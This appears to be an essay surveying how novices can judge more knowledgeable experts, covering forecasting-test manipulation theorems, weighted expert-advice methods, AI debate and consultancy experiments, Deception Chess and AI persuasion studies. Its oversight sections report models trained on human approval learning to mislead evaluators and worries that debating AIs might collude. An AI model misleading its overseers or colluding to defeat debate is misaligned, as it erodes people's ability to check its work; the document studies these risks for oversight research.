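$$\max_{\zeta}\,\min_{s}\,\Pr(\zeta \text{ passes on } s) \;=\; \min_{P}\,\max_{f}\,\Pr(f \text{ passes under } P) \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon.$$

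The evaluator's fairness to real experts lets the pretender pass, because step 2 works only if she accepts the truth, whatever it turns out to be.

Collecting more data won't fix this. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no deadline, where the pretender's chance of passing drops by only an arbitrarily small amount. Their result required any rejection to come at some definite date, but Shmaya (2008) removed that condition.

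Fines don't help either. Suppose a town pays a forecaster £1,000 and fines him £50,000 if he fails a test that wrongly rejects a real expert one time in 100. The expert expects to lose £500 in fines, so he takes the job. But the pretender can reduce his risk of failing to practically the same level, so he takes it too.

A pretender who passes the test may still make forecasts that stay far from the true chances, as Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) point out in *A nonmanipulable test*. The evaluator can't tell this from the verdict, which she could have predicted before the first day.

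### Ways out and what they cost

The proof assumes that the pretender knows the test, or at least how likely the evaluator is to choose each of several tests. If he doesn't, no single strategy protects him against every fair test. But to pick a test that will catch him, she may have to know how he randomises. Each would rather choose after learning the other's choice, so keeping the test secret may help her catch him but doesn't guarantee it.

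The evaluator can also demand the forecaster's whole theory on the first day, including what he would forecast after every possible run of weather. In the 2009 paper, Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test of such theories that accepts the true one and that no pretender can be sure of passing. But a theory covering 30 days contains about a billion forecasts, and the test may take a very long time to expose a pretender. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, prove that whichever fair test the evaluator uses, a pretender can choose any number of days in advance and almost certainly avoid rejection for that long.

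The same paper makes a more practical suggestion: admit only bold theories, whose forecasts keep some minimum average distance from 50 percent. The evaluator takes the probability the forecaster gave to the sequence of weather that occurred, and divides it by the probability of a fair coin producing the same sequence. The forecaster passes if the ratio reaches some threshold, such as 20.

Suppose that each day a forecaster gives either rain or dry weather an 80 percent chance. If the weather he favours occurs on 80 days out of 100, the ratio is $1.6^{80} \times 0.4^{20}$, or about 235 million. If it occurs on only 50, the ratio is about one five-billionth. To pass, he needs it to occur on at least 69 of the 100 days.

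No pretender can be sure of reaching 20. If the weather really came from a fair coin, the average ratio over all $2^t$ sequences would be 1 for any forecasting rule, because

$$\sum_s 2^{-t} \cdot \frac{P(s)}{2^{-t}} = \sum_s P(s) = 1,$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability the forecaster gives to the sequence $s$. Nobody could then reach 20 more than one time in 20. So however the pretender randomises, there is at least one sequence on which he fails 95 percent of the time. The minimax proof no longer works because the opponent can mix bold kinds of weather into a fair coin, and the pretender isn't allowed to announce a fair coin. The test that accepted only "certain rain" and "certainly dry" was an extreme case of this.

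The drawback is that the evaluator dismisses an honest expert who rightly says that the chances are even. An expert on exchange rates might often have to say that about tomorrow. The protection also covers only some sequences of outcomes. In a desert, anyone who forecasts a 5 percent chance of rain every day will pass.

The evaluator could also assume something about the weather itself. If she knew that every day had the same chance of rain, independent of the other days, she could estimate that chance from the records and wouldn't need a forecaster. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) assumes less, only that the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on the order of its wet and dry days. Under that assumption, there is a test that pretenders can't pass, but it needs unlimited data. With any finite amount, they can still pass.

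Comparing rival forecasters works better. Foster and Vohra describe a 2008 result by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein about two forecasters, one of whom knows the true chances. The evaluator checks which of them gave the actual weather a higher probability. By the same argument as with the coin, the pretender has at most one chance in 20 of giving it a probability at least 20 times as high as the expert did. If his forecasts are nearly identical to the expert's, the evaluator may not be able to tell the two apart, but then she loses little by listening to him.

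Comparing two experts' predictions solves the novice's problem only if she already knows that one of them is genuine. Otherwise the better record may not show knowledge, since one of two astrologers will usually have a better record than the other. Foster and Vohra report that Olszewski and Sandroni later showed that if none of the rivals knows the truth, they can independently produce false forecasts that pass a test meant to identify someone who does.

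The last solution is to make cheating take too much computation. The minimax theorem shows that a winning mixture exists, but the pretender still has to compute it. Lance Fortnow and Vohra (2009) designed a test that reads wet and dry days as the binary digits of a large number, followed by its factors. A forecaster fails if the correct factors appear and he had given them a low probability. The evaluator can check the factors by multiplying them, but a pretender would have to factor large numbers to be safe on every sequence, which is probably impractical.

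Nobody would use this test on a meteorologist, because real weather doesn't reveal the factors of numbers. The test also relies on the unproved belief that factoring is hard. If that belief is right, the test shows that no quick, general recipe passes every quick test. Foster and Vohra draw the practical lesson that passing a simple test is weak evidence for a far more complicated forecaster.

### Doing nearly as well as the best expert

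An evaluator who only wants good forecasts may not need to know who is genuine. Suppose ten people answer a series of yes-or-no questions and one of them is never wrong. On each question, the evaluator follows the majority and then drops everyone who was wrong. Whenever she makes a mistake, she drops at least half of the remaining people. Their number falls from ten to at most five, then two, then one, so she makes no more than three mistakes, even if the other nine are frauds.

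Usually nobody is perfect, so she lowers people's weights instead of dropping them. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction with expert advice*, proposes this method from machine learning for Goldman's novice. Let $L_i$ be the total error of expert $i$ so far, where each round adds the distance between the forecast and the outcome, from 0 to 1. If $f_i$ is the expert's new forecast, the novice forecasts

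$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\eta L_i} f_i}{\sum_i e^{-\eta L_i}}.$$

The number $\eta$ sets how harshly she punishes errors. When her own forecast is bad, experts with a lot of weight must have been wrong, so the total weight shrinks. But the total can never fall below the weight of the best expert. With $M$ experts and $T$ forecasts, this leads to the standard bound

$$L_{\text{novice}} - L_{\text{best}} \;\le\; \frac{\ln M}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

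The right side is smallest when $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln M / T}$, which gives

$$L_{\text{novice}} - L_{\text{best}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{T \ln M}{2}}.$$

For 10 experts and 1,000 forecasts, this is $\sqrt{1000 \times 2.303 / 2}$, or about 34. Each outright error then cuts an expert's weight by about 13 percent. If the novice has to answer yes or no, she picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to weight, and repeats that expert's answer. The bound then applies to her expected number of errors, which is at most about 134 if the best expert makes 100.

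The novice has to randomise her answers for the same reason as the pretender. Suppose one expert always says yes and another always says no. Over 1,000 questions, an opponent who could predict the novice's answers could make her wrong every time, although one of the two experts would be wrong at most 500 times.

The bound holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, and it doesn't assume that the experts are honest or competent. Adding charlatans raises it slowly, from 34 with 10 experts to 59 with 1,000.

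This is consistent with the theorems about pretenders, because the novice never finds out whether anyone knows anything. Herrmann says the method in a sense "answers the question by changing it". If the best of the ten is wrong 480 times in 1,000, the novice's guarantee is no better than tossing a coin. The bound also covers only the total so far, so it doesn't show who will be right next. *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* similarly argues that when philosophers use these theorems to defend scientific reasoning, the theorems at best justify following the scientific method for now.

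### Outcomes the novice can read

All these results assume that outcomes arrive and that the novice can tell what they are, as she can with an eclipse. She can't update any weights until she learns the outcome, which may take decades or never happen.

Predictions need careful wording even when the event is observable. If experts predict which team will win a match and an earthquake stops play, they will argue over who was right. Herrmann uses Tetlock's check, which is whether a clairvoyant could score the forecasts without asking what anyone meant.

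Her own decisions may also change the outcome. A housing policy, for example, can change the prices that the experts were predicting, and nobody will see what would have happened without it. By contrast, a city's choice to spend 60 or 80 percent of its disaster budget on heatstroke doesn't affect whether a hurricane comes.

Another weakness is that the bound uses the same fixed scale for every error. An expert could earn a high weight on 900 forecasts of light showers and then mislead the novice about a flood. That mistake would add at most one to the novice's total error, even though the flood could destroy the town. The novice can assign floods a larger loss in advance, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest possible loss.

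Someone also has to choose which forecasts belong in one series. Herrmann imagines an official who expects her favoured experts to do well on military matters and cyber security but badly on the environment. She puts all three subjects into one series called "security", so that her experts keep a high weight on environmental questions. Herrmann thinks people would notice this, and recommends narrow series such as quarterly inflation. But a quarterly series takes 250 years to reach 1,000 forecasts. After ten years it has only 40, and with ten experts the bound then allows nearly 7 extra errors.

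## Experiments with judges who know less than those they judge

A novice who follows inflation forecasts eventually learns the right answers, but a patient reading a chatbot's medical advice usually has to judge it before finding out whether it is right. Researchers study people in the patient's position by asking them questions whose answers the researchers already know, as the Thai scientists did with the four boxes, and counting how often the participants judge correctly with and without help.

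The results depend on what the judges lack. Judges with an information gap lack facts that the expert has, often because experimenters have hidden a text from them, while judges with a skill gap couldn't use the facts even if they had them. The machine analogy concerns a skill gap, because Campbell's engineers had every part of the missile in front of them and still didn't recognise the engine.

### Debates about a hidden story

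In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly.

Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with human debaters. The judges answered questions about a story they hadn't read, while the debaters had the text and could quote from it. Judges who heard a debate were right 84 percent of the time. Other judges were right 74 percent of the time under "consultancy", in which they heard a single expert who defended the wrong answer in half the cases. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time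 with a debate and 60 percent without any help.

These judges lacked information but not skill. They could read as well as anyone, and could have looked up the answer if they had been given the story. The debate helped by showing them the relevant passages.

Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models as judges and added tasks in which no text was hidden from the judge. Debate did better than consultancy. But when no text was hidden, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate did not consistently do better than a judge answering alone.

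In the same year, Wen and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* studied the effects of training a model to win human approval. People had three to ten minutes to check each answer. After the training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. With more time, some of them might have caught more errors, but their approval still became a worse sign of quality once the model was trained to win it.

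### Judges who begin with the wrong belief

Later experimenters chose claims that the judges already had opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim, and in others a single copy defended a side the researchers had picked at random. The judges could question the AIs, which had reference sources that the judges lacked.

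Carro and colleagues had 507 people judge debates about little-known science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each took three turns of at most 100 words and had no hidden text. Each judge read only one debate, so earlier debates could not affect their judgment.

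| Claims | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology | Debate, followed by a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |

People with sceptical views on COVID-19 and people with mainstream views each gained about seven points from debate. Consultancy left the average almost unchanged because large movements in opposite directions cancelled out. The judges responded to the truth to some extent, since 75 percent of those who started with the wrong answer changed their minds when the consultant argued for the right one. But a skilled consultant arguing for a falsehood still changed the minds of 51 percent of those who had started with the right answer.

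Consultancy also left the judges badly overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judge is right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always states 50 percent confidence scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, so when they heard only one adviser, they would have scored better by always stating 50 percent.

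The gain that Carro and colleagues report looks larger than it is. Their percentages correspond to 38 of 92 judges being right before the debate and 53 after it. People who start below 50 percent can improve just by becoming unsure and guessing, and 92 guessers would get at least 53 right about 9 percent of the time. The evidence is stronger if we include the judges who read a debate before discussing it in groups. Of the more than 200 people in both sets, 61.3 percent were right after the debate, which guessing would very rarely produce. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and had no specialists check them, so a few of the "right" answers may be wrong.

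Nobody had hidden a text from these judges, but they still lacked information more than skill. Once a debater mentions that Concorde carried paying passengers, a judge who knows no aeronautics can see that supersonic passenger aircraft existed. The researchers acknowledge that their questions were hard because of specialised content and didn't require long chains of reasoning. The debate helped people judge because they learned something from it, as with the visitor who explained the air conditioner. What they learned may also have helped with related claims, but the gain in the last row of the table wasn't statistically significant.

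Judges who were confident after a debate were right more often. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but they were only about a quarter of the judges. Someone who relies on such judges could therefore accept only the confident answers and leave the other questions open.

Combining several judges helped as well. Three independent judges, each right with probability $p$, produce a correct majority with probability

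$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

If three people each have an independent probability $p$ of being right, their majority vote is right about 65 percent of the time when $p$ is 60 percent, but only 35 percent of the time when $p$ is 40 percent. Voting therefore lowers accuracy when people are more likely to be wrong than right. Carro and colleagues found that group votes were right 43 percent of the time before the debates and 62.5 percent after. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised accuracy after the debates to 65 percent. Discussing the debate for a few minutes left accuracy at about 63 percent.

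### When the judge already knows the AI's answer

In a debate experiment, the judge doesn't know which side the AI would have taken on its own. A chatbot user sees the AI's answer straight away and probably knows that it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recreated the chatbot user's situation. They asked 192 people questions that required specialised knowledge the participants were unlikely to have. A version of GPT-4 answered 75 percent of these questions correctly, and the researchers told the participants that it was right most of the time but not always. Everyone could talk to the model before deciding, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers.

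Reading both arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online, half of them with guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

A judge who always accepts the answers of such a model is right 75 percent of the time, and it is surprisingly hard to do better. Suppose the model is right with probability $q$, and the judge rejects a fraction $r_w$ of its wrong answers and $r_c$ of its correct ones. With two possible answers, the judge is right with probability

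$$q(1-r_c) + (1-q)\,r_w,$$

which is greater than $q$ only if

$$\frac{r_w}{r_c} > \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

To be right more often than by accepting every answer, a judge of a model that is right 75 percent of the time must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the model is right 99 percent of the time, the ratio must exceed 99. So as a model improves, a person with some ability to spot errors may do worse by using that ability than by accepting every answer. But accepting every answer would be a poor policy if the rare errors were disastrous, since it catches none of them.

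An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, because people working with a language model did better than the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. The longer conversations may have been about harder questions, but the pattern also suggests a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise copying the model.

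Suppose you know the answer to a fifth of the two-choice questions and the model is right on 75 percent of the rest. Alone, guessing on the rest, you would get $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5$, or 60 percent. Using the model's answers for the rest, you would get $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.75$, or 80 percent, without assessing any answer beyond your knowledge. That also beats the model alone, unless the model already knows everything you know.

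### Weaker AI systems as judges

If AI systems produce more work than people can judge, weaker AI systems might judge it instead. Carro and colleagues repeated their experiment with several models as judges, and debate made some more accurate and others less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, although that fall might be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72 to 48 percent.

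The larger models could probably answer most of the questions from their training alone, so a debate could do little except change their correct answers to wrong ones. The experimenters also told some models to adopt a false belief, but a model that kept asserting it may only have been following instructions.

In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer during discussion 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. This is consistent with the earlier point about engineers who merely repeat each other. But the judges in the mixed panels were also assigned different personalities, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

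*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other contests between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the results, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength, but every method did worse as the system under oversight got stronger. The 2025 paper notes that simple debate assumes both debaters will really oppose each other. Yudkowsky's worry that two AIs might strike a deal concerns this assumption.

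### Two games of chess with lying advisers

A beginner and a master at chess can both see the whole board, so the gap between them is one of skill. In 2023 members of the forum LessWrong used chess to imitate the position of people who rely on AI advisers that may be dishonest. A weak player faces a computer opponent that should beat him, and three stronger players advise him. One adviser wants him to win, and the other two secretly want him to lose. The organiser, who posts as Zane, reports the first game in *Deception Chess*.

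The player, Alex, had a strength of roughly 800 to 900 on the American rating scale. His advisers were at about 1500 to 1600, and Zane put the computer at 1200 to 1300. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 400 points below his opponent scores

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{400/400}} = \frac{1}{11},$$

or about 9 percent of the available points. Alex won, so the advice probably helped, though the ratings were guesses and the computer gave away several pawns.

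Alex judged the moves and didn't try to test the advisers. He treated agreement among all three as a strong signal and avoided risky positions. He found it much easier to compare the suggested moves than to think of a good one himself, which is what Christiano would expect. But at the end he thought it 70 percent likely that one of the liars, who posts as Aphyer, was the honest adviser.

Aphyer had given good advice to gain Alex's trust, planning to betray him later, but the game ended too soon. At one point Aphyer invented a worry that Alex's queen might get trapped, to steer Alex away from what all the advisers thought was the best move. Computer analysis later showed that the worry was correct and that the move, which the honest adviser Zane had recommended, was a blunder. Zane later suggested a sound pawn sacrifice, and Alex turned it down because it looked like a trick. So an honest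 expert can lose trust by giving good advice that a novice can't understand.

The gap in skill was wider in the second game. The player was new to chess and sometimes confused by the notation, while his advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Late in the game, one liar told him to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but the player was running out of time and took it. He lost his queen on the next move, and then the game. Yet he had been sure that the adviser who suggested the capture was lying. When he learned afterwards that there was a second liar, he correctly identified that person with 90 percent confidence.

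One player chose good moves while trusting the wrong adviser, whereas the other spotted a liar but followed his advice anyway. In the second game, the advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with the player, so they relied on general principles, which a liar can cite as easily as an honest expert can.

Zane thought the second game was less informative because of the confusion about notation and the short time. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people who rely on AI advisers will also be confused and in a hurry. Another proposed letting the advisers play the position out against each other and copying whoever won, which would force even the liars to find good moves. Zane ruled this out because nobody can try a plan for the whole world several times before carrying it out.

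Zane never organised a third game. Two games can't show how often a novice succeeds or how the chances change as the gap grows.

### A second expert in front of a mock jury

American courts rely on opposing experts to expose bad science. Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, tested whether this works. People acting as jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert for the defence described research that was either sound or flawed. Depending on the version, the prosecution called no expert, one who gave standard testimony, or one who specifically addressed the defence expert's methods.

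The opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony, whatever its quality. If the opposing expert had helped them to judge the research, they would have trusted flawed research less and sound research about as much as before.

Suppose jurors hear equal amounts of sound and flawed testimony and, without an opponent, accept 70 percent of each. If an opponent lowers both rates to 50 percent, jurors accept less flawed testimony, but their acceptance is still no evidence that testimony is sound. If the opponent lowers only the rate for flawed testimony, to 35 percent, the testimony jurors accept is twice as likely to be sound as flawed.

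These jurors lacked the skill to tell good research methods from bad, even though the transcript described the research and, in one version, the opposing expert discussed its methods. This supports Brewer's view that jurors need to understand how science works, but it doesn't show that they can't learn enough during a trial. Jones and Kovera (2015) later reported, in *A Demonstrative Helps Opposing Expert Testimony Sensitize Jurors to the Validity of Scientific Evidence*, that an opposing expert could help jurors notice the difference when a visual aid accompanied the testimony. Real jurors also hear cross-examination and discuss the evidence together, unlike a person reading a transcript alone.

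### Persuasion by volume

Someone who judges experts by how well they argue assumes that people who know more make better arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

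The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems shifted opinions by a further 4.6 points. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI, they were still 4.1 points behind.

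Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

This weakens Goldman's test of whether an expert answers every objection. An AI with unlimited space can answer every point within seconds, while its human opponent will leave some unanswered for lack of time. The novice may then mistake speed for knowledge, even if he ignores polish and charm. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among better-informed people (5.4 points).

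The experiment doesn't show that the AI misled anyone, because policy proposals have no known right answer and someone who offers many true and relevant facts should be persuasive. To test whether people can resist many false or selective facts, researchers would have to assign the AI to argue for both true and false claims, as Rahman and colleagues did. In their study and in the one by Carro and colleagues, the opposing debaters were copies of the same model, so neither could win by writing faster. A court or council can copy this by giving both sides the same space and time.

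In another part of the study, AI systems raised more than three times as much for a charity as professional canvassers did, so the effect isn't limited to what people say in surveys.

### Specialists outside their specialty

Specialists become novices again a short distance from their own work, though they are harder to recognise as novices than jurors or chess beginners. To test AI systems, Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026), in *SFBench*, asked ten materials scientists to write 197 claims about what current technology can achieve in batteries, aerospace alloys, superconductors and thin films. The scientist who wrote each claim scored its feasibility from −2 to 2, and a second specialist in the same area scored it independently.

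They measured agreement with a weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of claims that the author scored $i$ and the reviewer scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share we'd expect if their scores were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The first round gave 0.56. Where the two scores had opposite signs, the author then revised the claim, and sometimes its score, in response to the reviewer's comments, and kappa rose to 0.74. Part of the improvement came from clearer wording, and part may have come from authors adopting the reviewer's opinion.

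The scientists tended to write claims so close to their own research that a colleague in the same area often couldn't assess them with confidence, so the organisers had to ask for claims that another specialist could reasonably judge. Costello and colleagues remark that human experts are often very accurate within a narrow topic but only moderately accurate outside their specialty. They noticed this while building the test and didn't measure how well superconductor experts judge alloys. If they are right, this supports Levy's comparison between novices and experts outside their field. It also means that advice to ask a materials scientist is poor unless it specifies the scientist's specialty.

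Claims that something couldn't work were also easier to judge than claims that it could. A specialist needed only one fatal flaw to explain why something couldn't work, but had to address every important requirement to explain why it could. The same is true of software security.

### Why a second voice helps some judges and not others

Opposing arguments made AI debate judges more accurate but made mock jurors distrust everyone. Part of the difference comes from the questions they were asked. A debate judge has to pick one of two statements, exactly one of which is true, so the result can't show whether the judge doubted both debaters equally, while a juror can reject both experts. If the debate experiments had offered "I can't tell" as an answer, some of the apparent disagreement between the findings might have disappeared.

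The subject of the argument matters too, and debate has worked best when the judges lacked information. A debater can give the judge a missing fact about aircraft or masks, but an opposing expert who says that a study lacked a control group helps only jurors who understand why that matters. The judges lacked skill in the chess games, which produced one win and one loss, and in the mock trial, where the jury became more suspicious but no more discerning.

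Rahman and colleagues found that hearing arguments on both sides helped judges, but Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit. In Rahman's COVID-19 debates, the judges had no reason to favour either AI beforehand. Recchia's participants knew they were checking a model that was usually right, so a well-made argument for the other answer was more likely to mislead them than to correct them. Results from evenly matched debates may therefore overstate how much debate will help people who already know a reliable AI's answer.

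Even the good results are modest. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time, as the judges of the COVID-19 debates were, should act on that judgement only if the possible loss is less than about 2.3 times the possible gain. Approving a dam would require much higher accuracy, because the possible loss is far larger relative to the gain.

A better test of the machine analogy would give judges all the relevant facts and vary only their ability to use them. For example, specialists could debate claims like those in *SFBench* in front of three groups who can all read the same papers: colleagues from the same area, engineers from other fields, and people with no scientific training. If the untrained judges improved as much as the engineers, that would be evidence against the knowledge requirement even where the case for it looks strongest.

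## Missing knowledge and missing ability

If the untrained judges in such an experiment did badly, it could be because nobody had taught them enough or because no amount of teaching would have helped. The machine analogies conflate these explanations. A visitor could teach a person from the tenth century why an air conditioner works, but could never teach a chimpanzee.

The difference between missing knowledge and missing ability hardly matters if a person and a chimpanzee have to judge a sketch of a machine today, because both will fail. If they have a year, the person can learn enough to judge the sketch, but the chimpanzee will still need to see the machine running.

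Like the tenth-century person, a patient facing a doctor mostly lacks knowledge rather than ability. The doctor has the same kind of brain and once knew no medicine either. Some patients could never pass medical exams, but they could learn some of what she knows. People disagree much more about a human facing a far more capable mind, such as an advanced AI or an alien.

### The case for limits that teaching cannot remove

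The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that thing. Monkeys are closed to electrons, and McGinn thinks humans are closed to the link between mind and brain. Kuhn, in *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, quotes him calling it "a mystery that human intelligence will never unravel". McGinn doesn't think the link is supernatural.

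1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness.
2. People could identify that property only through introspection or by observing brains.
3. Introspection reveals experiences but not how the brain produces them.
4. Observation reveals cells and chemicals but never an experience.
5. So people cannot identify the property.

Step 2 is open to doubt. Nobody has seen an electron or found one by introspection, but physicists inferred electrons from things they could see. McGinn answers that theories built on observations of the brain will only add more physical properties of the same general kind. That may be true, but it is a prediction about theories nobody has written yet. According to *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* (Arias Domínguez, 2019), McGinn acknowledges that his thesis expresses an intuition and isn't properly an argument.

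Vlerick and Boudry (2017) list Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor and Thomas Nagel as pessimists alongside McGinn, and object that McGinn confuses having a correct theory with finding it intelligible. Physicists predict experimental results very accurately with quantum mechanics, though many say they can't picture what it describes. *An Evaluation of McGinn's Thesis of Cognitive Closure* replies on McGinn's behalf that a person has no real access to something without an inner grasp of it. An evaluator can often manage without that grasp, because a theory he can use to check predictions may be enough.

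McGinn's thesis also doesn't support the claim that patients can't judge doctors. The thesis concerns a whole type of mind, so if he is right, doctors don't understand consciousness either.

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) argues for a much broader limit. Brains use a lot of energy for their weight, so natural selection should leave an animal with little more intelligence than it needs. Our ancestors needed enough to hunt and gather on the African savanna. If understanding all of reality takes abilities that were useless there, we probably don't have them.

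Wolpert asks why humans have abilities that were useless on the savanna, such as particle physics. He suggests that people invented tools for thinking, such as writing and computers, which helped them invent better ones. This is the best reason to doubt his pessimism, since the tools are still improving. He replies that the tools may have enlarged our original abilities without adding any new kind. But he doesn't say how to tell the difference, and it isn't obvious whether long division on paper is a new ability or just a better memory.

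Wolpert also offers a statistical argument, which he calls crude. Every other species on Earth is unable to understand something that human science covers. By Laplace's rule of succession, if all $n$ cases so far lack a feature, the chance that the next one has it is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

We can't estimate the chance that humans can understand all of reality by counting the other species that can't, because we already know that humans are unusual. If a billion other species can't, treating humans as one more random sample gives them about a one in a billion chance. The same calculation gives humans about a one in a billion chance of being able to do long division, since no other species can do that either.

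Wolpert's most original argument concerns the form of mathematics. The statement "1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five symbols, and every proof is a finite sequence of such strings. Human conversation has the same form. Wolpert finds it suspicious that a format people developed for talking around a campfire would be exactly right for describing the universe. An ant that could reason only in scent trails might think the same of scent trails. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't even conceive of a question, and he asks whether there is something just as basic that we can't conceive of.

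A language whose expressions are finite strings from a finite alphabet has only as many expressions as there are counting numbers. There are more real numbers than that, so most of them have no description in the language. But mathematicians proved this with finite strings, so people can use a limited language to discover at least some of its limits. Wolpert would say that he means limits we cannot conceive of. By that standard, nobody could give an example, because describing a limit would show that we can conceive of it.

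He admits that his essay is also a finite string of symbols, so by its own reasoning its argument may be incomplete. He compares this to Gödel's proof that mathematics can't fully establish its own consistency, and notes that mathematicians still trust their theorems. The comparison is a fair defence against the charge of self-contradiction, but the limit remains a possibility that nobody has shown to be real.

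Even a permanent limit on understanding wouldn't rule out all judgement. The colour-blind man verified that two balls were different, though he will never see the difference. A far more capable mind could likewise earn trust through its track record, even if people could never learn what it knew.

### Deutsch's answer to the chimpanzee

The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The physicist David Deutsch denies that any such limit exists, and the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the passage in which he answers Rees. Berry (2011), in a review of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, calls the book "profoundly optimistic".

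1. If our brains only lack speed or memory, we can make up for that with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper.
2. If we lack something that no machine could supply, then the world is not explicable.
3. To say that the world is not explicable is in effect to appeal to the supernatural.

Step 1 relies on the fact that a universal computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil can also carry out any program, line by line, but a chimpanzee can't. This gives Deutsch a reason to think the gap between chimpanzees and humans is unlike any gap between humans and a cleverer mind. He also guesses that any true AI would be a general-purpose explainer like us. On his view, a human facing such an AI is always in the position of the tenth-century person.

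Someone can carry out a program without understanding what it does. A commenter in the discussion recalls John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook. Another points out that Deutsch treats explaining as more than computing. If it is, the universality of computers doesn't show that people can understand every explanation.

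Step 2 has a more serious gap, because something can be explicable without being explicable to us. Chimpanzees can't understand the tides, though the tides aren't supernatural. Deutsch also needs the premise that a mind able to understand some explanations can, with help, understand all of them. He allows that there could conceivably be several levels of this kind of universality, and only "tentatively" assumes that there aren't.

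History gives him some support. People have explained heredity, lightning and the light of the stars, all of which once seemed impossible to explain. But we would have a list of successes like this even if some things were permanently beyond us, because the list includes only what we have managed to explain.

### When understanding comes too late

Even if Deutsch is right about what people could understand in principle, this may not help an evaluator. A person following one step every second would need about 32,000 years to get through an explanation with a trillion steps. A computer could go through the steps for her, but she would then have to trust the computer.

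Another commenter imagines explaining to himself as a small child how group theory, a branch of algebra, applies to the physics of semiconductors. The child could have learned to manipulate the symbols, but he wouldn't have known why he was doing it or been able to work out a part he forgot. He did understand it after many years of school. Goldman's novices are in a similar position, since they have to judge before they could finish learning.

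Even if each explanation is short, there can be too many for one person to learn. Suppose an AI produces ten new ideas a week and a person needs a week to learn one. After a year she understands 52 of the 520, although she was able to learn any one of them.

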